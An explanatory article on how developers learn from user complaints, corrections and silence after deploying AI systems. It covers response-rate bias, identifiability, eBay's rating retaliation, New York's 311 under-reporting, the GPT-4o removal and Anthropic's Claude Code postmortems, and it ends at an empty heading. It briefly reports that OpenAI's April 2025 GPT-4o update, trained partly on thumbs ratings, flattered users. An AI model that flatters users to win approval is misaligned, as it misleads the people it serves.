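# Learning from user complaints, corrections and silence after an AI system is deployed

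## What users report and what they leave unsaid

User feedback on a deployed AI system is evidence about its performance from the people who use it. Some of this evidence is deliberate, as when a user presses a thumbs-down button or writes a report. Some is behaviour that the developer has to interpret, as when a programmer deletes code that an assistant has just written. Users usually don't comment at all. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and recommender systems (software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show) use the evidence to judge how well a system serves its users, find its faults and train later versions. But the users who comment are not a random sample of all users, so a tally of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can differ greatly from what users as a whole think.

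### The signals a developer receives

Explicit feedback is a judgment the user deliberately gives. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024, *Constraining Participation*) surveyed 526 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which then offered three ways to give feedback. Users could rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment in a text box that opened after they did so, or, if they had asked for a second answer, say whether it was better or worse than the first. Of the respondents, 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had compared two answers and 29% had written a comment. They came from AI forums, the researchers' own social media and a paid panel screened with questions about chatbot use and feedback, so the percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users. The ranking is easier to believe, since writing takes more effort than pressing a button.

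Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgment even though the user did not mean it as one. Search engines and recommender systems have long relied on it, mostly in the form of clicks. A chatbot puts its whole answer on the screen, which leaves users little to click on, and click data barely exist in many such systems, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). The paper uses the mouse pointer instead, on the theory that people point at the text they are interested in.

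Coding assistants provide more data on how users respond. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion with one key or ignores it. The tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor learns which suggestions people accepted. For its coding agent, which makes larger changes by itself, Cursor tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

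*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts follow-up messages that carry feedback into five types: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, asks for something the answer left out, or praises the answer. The paper calls all five implicit because the user didn't press a button. But a user who types "that's wrong" is deliberately judging the answer, while rephrasing a request only suggests a judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term loosely. It describes heart reactions to Meta's chatbot as implicit, although the user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

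A second distinction, based on content, is between complaints, in which the user reports that something went wrong, and corrections, in which the user also states or shows what the system should have done. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, apply the same idea in experiments that simulate three grades of feedback: the answer is wrong, the answer has this problem, the answer needs this fix. One of the faults they plant is a database command missing the condition that limits it to inactive accounts, so it deletes every account. "That's wrong" and "this deletes everybody" would both be complaints, while "restrict it to inactive accounts" would be a correction.

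*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 of their messages. Developers left thumbs ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. A language model that rated the tone of the follow-up messages marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. The sample excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so these figures leave out people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

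Leaving is the hardest behaviour to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and says this is because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Users who have lost patience also leave. An interaction counts as silence if the user gives no explicit feedback afterwards, even if they copied a paragraph or asked the same question three times during it.

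### Measuring, finding faults, training

Developers put these signals to three uses, and a skewed sample does different damage in each.

Gaps in user feedback affect measurement most directly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives an update to ChatGPT to a small number of users before releasing it and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, uses thumbs ratings to measure which work activities the chatbot handles more or less successfully. The researchers drew 100,000 conversations with at least one rating for that purpose, but warned of "strong selection bias" and did most of their analysis on a separate uniform sample of about the same size. Selection bias arises when interactions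 with feedback differ systematically from those without it, which makes the average rating wrong even if it is calculated correctly.

Data used to find faults can meet a much lower standard. One accurate report of a dangerous answer is useful even if only one user in a million would have bothered to send it. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a contest for such reports, with $500 in credits for each winner. Nam and colleagues recommend their tone ratings mainly for finding faults, by picking out conversations that an engineer should read.

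Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model to change how it behaves. A reward signal is the number that training is meant to increase. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update to the model makes highly rated responses more likely. Because users cannot rate every response a model writes during training, developers build a reward model, a second model that learns from past reactions to predict how users would judge a new response, and use its predictions as scores.

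Han and colleagues built a reward model from heart reactions, which about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received. They labelled a response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so the data did not distinguish a contented user who pressed nothing from a furious one. When a model is trained on such data, the skew in who reacts affects the model's behaviour as well as the figures on a dashboard. OpenAI used thumbs data as one of the reward signals in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

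### From satisfied users to visible approval

A developer wants to know the true satisfaction rate, q, which is the share of all interactions, including silent ones, that users would call satisfactory if asked. This rate reflects users' judgments, which can be mistaken. As Nam and colleagues point out, a user may be frustrated by a correct response or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

An average rating can also hide many failures from a developer. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students submitted their ChatGPT conversations, along with what they had wanted and how it went. Mean satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed to achieve the student's goal. The mean could be that high even if the failed conversations averaged about 1.5, provided every successful one scored 5. The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23.1%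 is not a failure rate for ChatGPT in general.

Two more quantities connect q to what the developer sees. The response rate r+ is the probability that a satisfied user gives explicit feedback, and r− is the same probability for a dissatisfied user. Suppose that the only feedback is a thumb, and that people press the one they mean. Out of N conversations, q·N satisfy the user, and these produce N·q·r+ thumbs-up. The remaining (1 − q)·N do not, and these produce N·(1 − q)·r− thumbs-down. Dividing the thumbs-up by all the thumbs makes N cancel:

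observed approval = q·r+ / (q·r+ + (1 − q)·r−)

If satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate (r+ = r−), the rates cancel and observed approval equals q, the true share of satisfied users. A low response rate then makes the figure noisier but doesn't bias it. If the rates differ, the figure is biased, because the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users multiplied by r+/r−.

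Suppose 90% of 10,000 conversations are satisfactory, r+ is 0.5% and r− is 5%. The 9,000 satisfied users then produce 45 thumbs-up, and the 1,000 dissatisfied users produce 50 thumbs-down. The developer sees only 47% approval, even though 90% of the conversations were satisfactory. This happens because satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied ones nine to one but are only a tenth as likely to leave a rating.

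These numbers are invented, but real gaps may be as large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, refer to a commercial deployment in which the feedback implied 34% quality and the corrected figure was 83%. Their source is an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% is described as a recovered value, so it is weaker evidence than a direct survey of those users.

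### Two counts cannot fix three unknowns

Anyone who knows the true rates can calculate the 47% thumbs-up share from the 90% satisfaction rate. The developer has to infer the satisfaction rate from the thumbs, and cannot do so from the thumbs alone. Suppose that only half of the 10,000 conversations were satisfactory, with r+ at 0.9% and r− at 1%. Then 5,000 satisfied users would produce 45 thumbs-up and 5,000 dissatisfied users would produce 50 thumbs-down, so the dashboard would show the same counts as it did with 90% satisfaction.

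Besides these two cases, any other value of q from about 0.5% to 99.5% also fits, provided that r+ equals 45 divided by the number of satisfied users and r− equals 50 divided by the number of dissatisfied users. Outside that range, one of the two rates would exceed 100%.

| True satisfaction (q) | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | r+ | r− | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
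| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 4.5% | 0.56% | 45 | 50 |
| 47.4% | 4,737 | 5,263 | 0.95% | 0.95% | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.9% | 1% | 45 | 50 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 45 | 50 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 0.45% | 50% | 45 | 50 |

Some rows are more plausible than others. For example, it would be unusual for a product's unhappy users to press a button half the time. But that is a judgment about how people behave, and it doesn't come from the counts. Taking the dashboard's 47% at face value also requires such a judgment, because that row assumes satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond.

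Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as "two equations in three unknowns". The total of 10,000 only converts the two counts into rates, so it does not supply a third equation. With ten million conversations, the developer would have 45,000 thumbs-up and 50,000 thumbs-down, with less random noise but the same choice of rows.

This is a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel case, an automatic judge that favours long answers. Without unbiased human ratings, having the judge score more examples makes the biased estimate more precise but never recovers the true value. To determine q, a developer needs a third piece of information, such as answers from a random sample of users.

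The same problem affects comparisons over time. If thumbs-down ratings rise from 50 to 100, twice as many users may be dissatisfied, or the same number may be dissatisfied but twice as likely to press the button, perhaps because a designer made it bigger.

### What one complaint, correction or silence is worth

Though the counts leave q open, single signals still carry information about single conversations, in very unequal amounts.

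Complaints are rare, and each one points to a specific response. In the example, there are 50 complaints in 10,000 conversations. If people press the button they mean to press, each complaint marks a conversation that went badly, and this is true in every row of the table. A thumbs-down without a comment shows which response displeased someone, but not why.

Corrections are rarer than complaints because they also say what the system should have done, which an engineer can check or a training process can use. Edits are plentiful where users work directly on the system's output, as programmers do when they rewrite suggested code. But the developer has to guess whether an edit repaired a fault or the programmer had a new idea.

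Silence is common and ambiguous. The example contains 9,905 silent conversations. If q is 90%, 8,955 of them went well and 950 did not, which means 19 out of 20 dissatisfied users said nothing. If q is 50%, the same conversations include 4,955 satisfied users and 4,950 dissatisfied ones. Because nearly everyone is silent, a developer also learns little from a particular user's silence. With q at 90%, the chance that a given user was dissatisfied is 10% before the developer checks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 9.6% after finding neither.

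### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians treat conversations without user feedback as missing data. The user would have had a judgment, but the record lacks it. Whether analysts can correct for the missing judgments depends on why users didn't give them.

Judgments are missing at random when, among conversations that share the features the developer can see, such as topic, the chance of recording a judgment doesn't depend on the judgment itself. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 conversations are about programming and 84% of those are satisfactory, while 96% of the other 5,000 are. Overall q is still 90%. If 2% of the programmers and 0.5% of the others respond, whether or not they are pleased, the programmers give 84 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, and the others give 24 and 1. Pooled approval is then 108 out of 125, or 86%, which is too low because programmers are over-represented.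 But approval within each topic is correct, and the developer knows that each topic makes up half of the use, so averaging 84% and 96% gives the correct figure of 90%.

Judgments are missing not at random when the chance of recording one depends on what the judgment would have been, even among conversations that look alike to the developer. This is true of the original example, where dissatisfied users respond ten times as readily as satisfied ones. If those response rates hold within both topics, the programmers give 21 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and the others give 24 and 10, so the totals are still 45 and 50. Approval is 34% among the programmers and 71% among the others. The averaging that worked before now gives about 53%, which is only slightly closer to the true 90% than the 47% from the combined totals.

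A developer cannot tell from thumbs ratings which of the two conditions applies. Morandi and Viswanathan assume in their simpler models that judgments are missing at random within each topic. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested directly without ground truth, such as a set of conversations whose quality people have judged separately.

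## Who gives feedback and who stays silent

The response rates r+ and r− summarize many users' decisions about whether to give feedback. Most research on those decisions is about shoppers, because eBay and other marketplaces were collecting ratings long before chatbots were common. The same person may give feedback in one setting and stay silent in another, so a developer can't assume that unhappy users always respond more often than happy ones.

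### What moves people to speak

Strong feelings are the best-documented motive for giving feedback. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The polarity of online reviews*. On most platforms, ratings cluster at the positive end, with some at the negative end and few in between. The researchers also confirmed with experiments and surveys that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review than people with moderate ones, and that this makes reviews less informative.

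Thumbs ratings hide the same effect. A delighted user and a mildly pleased one both count as satisfied in q, but the delighted one is more likely to press the button. If a new version delights users who were only mildly pleased with the old one, thumbs-up ratings will rise even though q has not changed.

Extreme ratings depend on more than who chooses to write a review. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so reviews would be more positive even if every buyer wrote one. Customers' standards for giving stars can also change over time. Wu, Fang and Sun, in *Shifting Standards or Changing Preferences?*, used language models to compare the text of nearly seven million Yelp reviews with their star ratings. They attribute 65% of the rise in five-star reviews to customers giving higher scores for similar experiences, and 80% of the rise in one-star reviews to worse experiences.

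The effort of giving feedback discourages people with mild opinions most, because a furious user will search through a menu for the complaint form. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. Others put the feedback option behind a long press or in a menu, and some offered it on the web but not on a phone. When they tested a prototype on 13 eBay users, all noticed thumbs icons placed below the AI's output, while some missed icons laid over an image.

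People also consider whether giving feedback will do any good. Some of the 13 doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. But people who are happy overall can still complain because they hope for a fix. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared written comments with satisfaction scores in two surveys and found that many users who gave high scores still left negative comments. A product can therefore receive many complaints even when most of its users like it.

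A dissatisfied user can also just leave. The usual terms for these two responses, "voice" for complaining and "exit" for going elsewhere, come from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Nam and colleagues studied exit among the Google developers by measuring the tone of each developer's messages over four weeks and checking whether they used the coding assistant in the next four. Those who didn't return had been somewhat more negative, but the correlation was weak (0.15), and developers stop using a tool for many reasons.

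When dissatisfied users leave, the approval rate can rise even if the product hasn't improved. In the earlier example, there were 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. If half the dissatisfied users leave and nothing else changes, the next month brings 45 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down, and approval rises from 47% to 64%.

### eBay's retaliation problem

On eBay, many buyers did not report complaints because they feared retaliation from sellers. Until 2007, a buyer and a seller could each rate the other positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and give the same one back. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found strong signs that sellers did this in about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but 0.35 when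 the buyer did. In more than 85% of cases where both sides left a bad rating, the seller's came after the buyer's.

Buyer and seller both gave bad ratings in under 1.2% of the transactions that both sides rated. The threat of retaliation mattered more, because buyers who expected it kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. Two thirds of eBay members with any ratings had a spotless record, although Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that about a fifth of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied.

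The obvious fix was to stop sellers from rating buyers, but that would also have removed a reason for buyers to rate successful sales, because sellers commonly offered a good rating in return for one. About 70% of traders on each side left ratings. If they had acted independently, both sides would have rated 49% of transactions, but both rated 64%. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers left ratings, sellers received them for about 41% of sales.

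Bolton and colleagues considered two designs that would keep some of this exchange. The first hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them or the deadline had passed. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, had made that change in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The second kept the open ratings and let buyers add private ones that sellers couldn't answer.

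Researchers tested both designs against the old system in a laboratory market. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller then decided what quality to deliver to the winner. The added private ratings raised the total gains from trade by 27%. Hiding both ratings raised the gains by 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. A seller with a feedback score of ten had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old system and about an 80% chance under either new design.

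eBay introduced the private ratings in spring 2007. Buyers scored the seller from one to five on the item description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges, and the seller saw only averages. Because buyers could now leave two ratings for one purchase, researchers could compare what they said openly with what they said in private. Of the buyers whose private scores averaged one, the worst possible, about 15% openly rated the seller positive. Among those who averaged two, the share was 30%. They had good reason: sellers retaliated against 46.8% of open negative ratings, but against only 0.4% of the buyers who hid the lowest score behind an open positive one.

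Insincere ratings are a more serious problem than silence. The formula for observed approval assumes that people's ratings match their opinions, but some of these buyers publicly gave positive ratings when they were dissatisfied. Correcting for response rates would still have counted them as satisfied.

In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) followed sellers who joined eBay in March 2011 and fitted a model of when buyers leave a rating. Buyers were more willing to rate after a good experience than after a bad one. Hui and colleagues suggest that buyers feared retaliation or felt uncomfortable speaking ill of someone. Discomfort is the likelier explanation, because since 2008 eBay had not let sellers give buyers negative or neutral ratings.

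In the model, buyers are also more likely to rate when a purchase has changed their opinion of the seller, since they then have something new to tell others. This fits the eBay data, in which buyers rated a seller's early transactions more often than later ones, when the seller's reputation was more settled. Hui and colleagues also studied negative ratings that buyers left by mistake and eBay later removed. After such a rating appeared, the seller's next buyers were more likely to leave a rating, and more likely to leave a negative one.

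Biased ratings can still be useful for comparisons. In simulations with the fitted model, 25 transactions were enough to tell a good seller from a bad one with over 95% accuracy, even though buyers underreported bad experiences. This works because bad sellers still get more negative ratings than good ones. Telling sellers apart this way is much easier than estimating how many transactions satisfied the buyer.

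### Chatbot users have less to fear

A chatbot can't damage the reputation of a user who complains, and complaining in the conversation may get the user a better answer. Nam and colleagues suggest this as a reason negative follow-up messages outnumbered positive ones in their logs, since praise gets the user nothing. Liu, Zhang and Choi found a similar imbalance in two public collections of chatbot conversations, where users' later messages often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback.

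Pressing thumbs-down usually doesn't improve the answer on the screen, so this motive should affect button ratings less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did find mostly positive ratings for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Of 563,612 rated interactions sampled from late 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The paper warns that raters are a self-selected group who may be more likely to rate notably helpful or bad interactions.

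Dissatisfied users may be more likely to give feedback even when most of the feedback is positive. The sample contains about four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. If 90% of all interactions were satisfactory, dissatisfied users were about 2.3 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. If 70% were satisfactory, satisfied users were about 1.7 times as likely to respond. Dissatisfied users responded at a higher rate only if more than 79.8% of all interactions were satisfactory.

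Morandi and Viswanathan describe a commercial deployment with an observed quality of 34% and a corrected quality of 83%. If the correction is right, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. Chatbot users may generally complain more readily than they praise, but thumbs data alone can't establish that for any particular product.

Designers also influence the direction of the bias. Nearly all the products that Frik and colleagues inspected asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or sought it in as much detail. Some asked for both on the web but only for negative feedback on a phone. If a product accepts only complaints, r+ is zero and observed approval is 0%, however satisfied its users are.

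Buttons can miss serious complaints too. Frik and colleagues asked the 13 eBay users to imagine various problems and report them. The users readily pressed thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer, but when the output seemed harmful, some ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for a separate way to report it. If they don't find one, the developer may receive more reports of unhelpful answers than of harmful ones.

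### Using duplicate reports to measure silence

Response rates also differ between groups of people. Some of the best measurements come from New York's 311 service, which takes residents' reports of potholes, fallen trees and similar problems. Like a developer with two thumbs counts, the city can't tell from the number of reports alone whether a neighbourhood that sends few has few fallen trees or few residents who report them.

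Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the two explanations by using several reports of the same incident. Their model assumes that, once a tree has fallen, residents report it independently at a constant average rate of λ reports a day. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the first report only as proof that the incident exists. Every incident in the records has at least one report, so counting the first one would make even quiet neighbourhoods look responsive.
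2. Count the later reports from other people until the city inspects the tree or a fixed limit, such as 100 days, runs out.
3. Add up the later reports for all similar incidents and divide by the total number of days watched. The result is an estimate of λ.
4. Take 1/λ as the average delay before the first report. Under a constant rate, the average wait for the next report is the same from any starting moment, including the unrecorded moment when the tree fell.

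Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported trees, and the city watches each tree for ten days after the first report. In the first neighbourhood, residents send 200 further reports over those 1,000 tree-days, so λ is 0.2 and the average delay is five days. In the second, they send 50, so λ is 0.05 and the average delay is 20 days. The second neighbourhood probably has more fallen trees, even though both have the same number of reported trees, because a fallen tree there has a 22% chance of still being unreported after 30 days, compared with 0.2% in the first.

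The researchers can decide when to stop counting based on reports that have already arrived, but not on the next one. If they stopped just before the second report, they would count no reports after the first for every incident, whatever the true rate.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They removed repeat reports by the same caller so that one persistent resident would not be counted as several. Residents reported urgent problems much sooner than minor ones, and for similar problems the average reporting delay in Queens was about twice that in Manhattan.

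| Problem | Average delay in Manhattan | Average delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between smaller areas. Rates were higher where more residents were white, had a college degree or had higher incomes. Some of the difference between places reflects how many people walk past a tree, because λ is a rate per incident, not per resident. But the links with income, education and race changed little when the researchers also accounted for population density.

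The method needs several people who can independently notice and report the same problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say that it doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most chatbot answers are also private, because only one user sees them. The method should work better for faults that many users encounter, and the researchers mention software bugs as a possible use. A developer could compare how quickly speakers of different languages report the same broken feature.

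### How a few users supply most of the feedback

A vocal minority is a small group of users whose share of the feedback is much larger than their share of the use. It can arise when the heaviest users are also the most likely to give feedback. Suppose that 50 of a product's 1,000 users have 20 conversations a week and rate 5% of them, while the other 950 have two conversations a week and rate 0.2%. The 50 heavy users produce 50 ratings a week and everyone else produces about four. So 5% of the users account for 34% of the conversations and 93% of the ratings.

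Few measured figures exist for chatbots. The thumbs ratings in Nam and colleagues' sample came from about 120 conversations, so at most 120 of the 372 developers gave any, and at least two thirds gave none in nine weeks. Chance alone would produce much the same result. If all 372 had used the assistant equally and been equally willing to rate it, 120 rated conversations would have come from about 103 people. When feedback is this rare, most users will be silent even if all are equally willing to give it. Showing that a vocal minority exists would require evidence that the same people rate repeatedly.

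Users who give ratings are not always the most loyal. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) studied Asta, an AI tool for searching and summarizing research, where users rated under 2% of the reports it wrote. Users who clicked links in a report were more likely to come back than users who gave a thumbs-up.

Frequent contributors can be more representative than occasional ones. According to a Columbia Business School summary of the review-polarity study, people who review many products are less selective about which experiences they share, so their ratings better reflect consumers' preferences. The researchers recommend giving these reviewers more weight. Similarly, a person who rates every conversation with an AI system includes the ordinary ones that others skip. However, frequent raters may not represent people who use the product differently.

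### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a dispute about a vocal minority in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints filling ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some users had lost a way of working, and others felt they had lost a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

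After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said it did so after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. In January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model again on February 13 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

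The protesters were certainly few beside ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, and 10,000 upvotes is one for every 70,000 of them. But upvotes are a poor measure of support, since most users never saw the post. It's also not clear that a vocal minority overrode the majority, because restoring GPT-4o as an option didn't stop anyone from using GPT-5. The majority lost little beyond whatever computing capacity the older model took up.

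The 0.1% figure could also understate how many people wanted the model. OpenAI didn't say whether it meant 0.1% of all users or only of those who could select GPT-4o. If it meant all users, the total includes many people who couldn't have chosen the model. If 5% of users had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose, which is still a small minority. GPT-4o's users would have made up at least half of those with access only if no more than 0.2% of all users had it.

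Timing is a bigger problem, because the January figure measures use five months after the protest. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes based on the protesters' feedback. Some people who had wanted GPT-4o in August may have been content with its successors, and others may have stopped using ChatGPT and so dropped out of the count. A person who used GPT-4o once a week would also have been counted on only one day in seven.

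A small percentage of users can be a lot of people. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000. The true number could be lower if OpenAI calculated the percentage from daily users.

A head-count also gives the same weight to someone who picked GPT-4o out of habit and someone who relied on it every night. *Who's in Charge?* found such reliance among Claude users, identifying 4,150 conversations in which they showed moderate or severe attachment to the chatbot, most often treating it as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner. Some were distressed at the thought of losing it. Because of such attachment, suddenly removing a model can hurt a few people badly while most barely notice. Strong attachment doesn't prove that a model is good for someone, especially a model known for flattering its users.

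On this evidence, the protesters were probably a small group with an unusually strong preference, and it was reasonable to give them the model back as an option. The criticism that they overrode the majority applies more strongly to what OpenAI did next. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which nearly everyone went on to use, but the protest gave no evidence of whether the users who had said nothing also wanted a warmer chatbot.

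## What complaints reveal and what they miss

Some people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down by mistake, which we left out of the 10,000-conversation example. A developer therefore needs to know how far to trust a single thumbs-down.

### What one complaint proves

Suppose 90% of the 10,000 conversations were satisfactory and 0.1% of satisfied users press thumbs-down by mistake. The 9,000 satisfied users then add nine mistaken complaints to the 50 from dissatisfied users. Since 50 of the 59 complaints are real, a thumbs-down raises the chance that a conversation went badly from 10% to about 85%.

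The developer can get close to this figure without knowing q. At a mistake rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 satisfied users would press the wrong thumb only about ten times, so roughly 49 or more of the 59 complaints should be real. The mistake rate matters much more than q. At 0.5%, satisfied users would make 45 mistaken complaints, and just over half of the 95 total complaints would be real.

Several complaints about the same answer are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on how many people saw it. If 20 users got the same stock answer and two complained, mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because at a rate of one mistaken complaint per 1,000 satisfied users, 20 would produce only 0.02 on average. If 2,000 users got it, two complaints are about what a good answer would produce.

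Even a real complaint proves only that the user was dissatisfied, and the cause may be a delay that made the answer better.

### When the number of complaints doubles

A doubled complaint count may reflect twice the dissatisfaction or twice the willingness to complain. With the mistaken presses included, the two cases look like this:

| Situation | q | r− | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
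| Before | 90% | 5% | 45 | 59 |
| Twice as many dissatisfied users | 80% | 5% | 40 | 108 |
| Twice the willingness to complain | 90% | 10% | 45 | 109 |

The thumbs-up count differs by five, but a count of 45 typically varies by about seven through chance alone. With a hundred times as many conversations, the difference would be clear, though the developer would still have to assume that satisfied users had not changed their rating habits.

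People can become more willing to complain even when the product hasn't changed, as happened on eBay after buyers left negative ratings by mistake. A widely shared post about a chatbot getting worse could have the same effect, because it gives people who had ignored bad answers a reason to report them.

Random variation in complaints can also hide a real fault. If a new bug spoils 100 of the 9,000 satisfactory conversations, it adds about five complaints to the usual 59, but the usual number already varies by about eight either way.

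### How users found faults that Anthropic's tests missed

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained widely that its work had become worse. According to Fortune (2026), executives first attributed the problems to changes that the company had already announced, which were meant to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use (tokens are the units of text that count towards a user's limit). On April 23, the company published a fuller explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

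| Change | Dates | Purpose | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper restarts | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers | Worse code |

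The first change was a response to users' complaints that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users then said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose the faster one for simple tasks. The original complaints had come from people bothered by the waits, so Anthropic could not tell from them how many others thought the waits were worthwhile.

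The second change was supposed to make Claude Code delete its old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so it went on working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, which a tally by topic would have counted as a different problem.

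Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. Neither employees' own use of the product nor the company's tests initially reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and human and automated code reviews had already missed it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

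The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers didn't find a problem until they ran a broader set of tests during the investigation and saw a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent reports through a feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Engineers could rerun an example and see the failure themselves, whereas the volume of complaints was ambiguous.

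Much the same had happened in the summer of 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes Anthropic's September postmortem on that earlier wave of complaints. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A server misconfiguration corrupted some models' output, and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, affected another model for almost two weeks. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and at first the reports looked like normal variation.

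A small fault can go on for weeks. Anthropic said in a status notice that one bug had affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4 and had become worse from August 29 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its postmortem, the company said that its evaluations had missed the decline in quality and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude shares the full conversation with Anthropic, so a complaint made this way also gives engineers evidence they might not otherwise be able to read.

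After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating user reports. Seven months later, its tests had again missed faults that users noticed. The 2025 bugs were in the systems that run the models and the 2026 faults were in products built on top of them, but in both cases passing the company's tests was weak evidence that the users were wrong.

Two postmortems can't show how often such waves of complaints are justified. A company has less reason to publish an investigation that found nothing, so outsiders are more likely to hear about the complaints that were justified.

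### Testing whether reports show harm to a group

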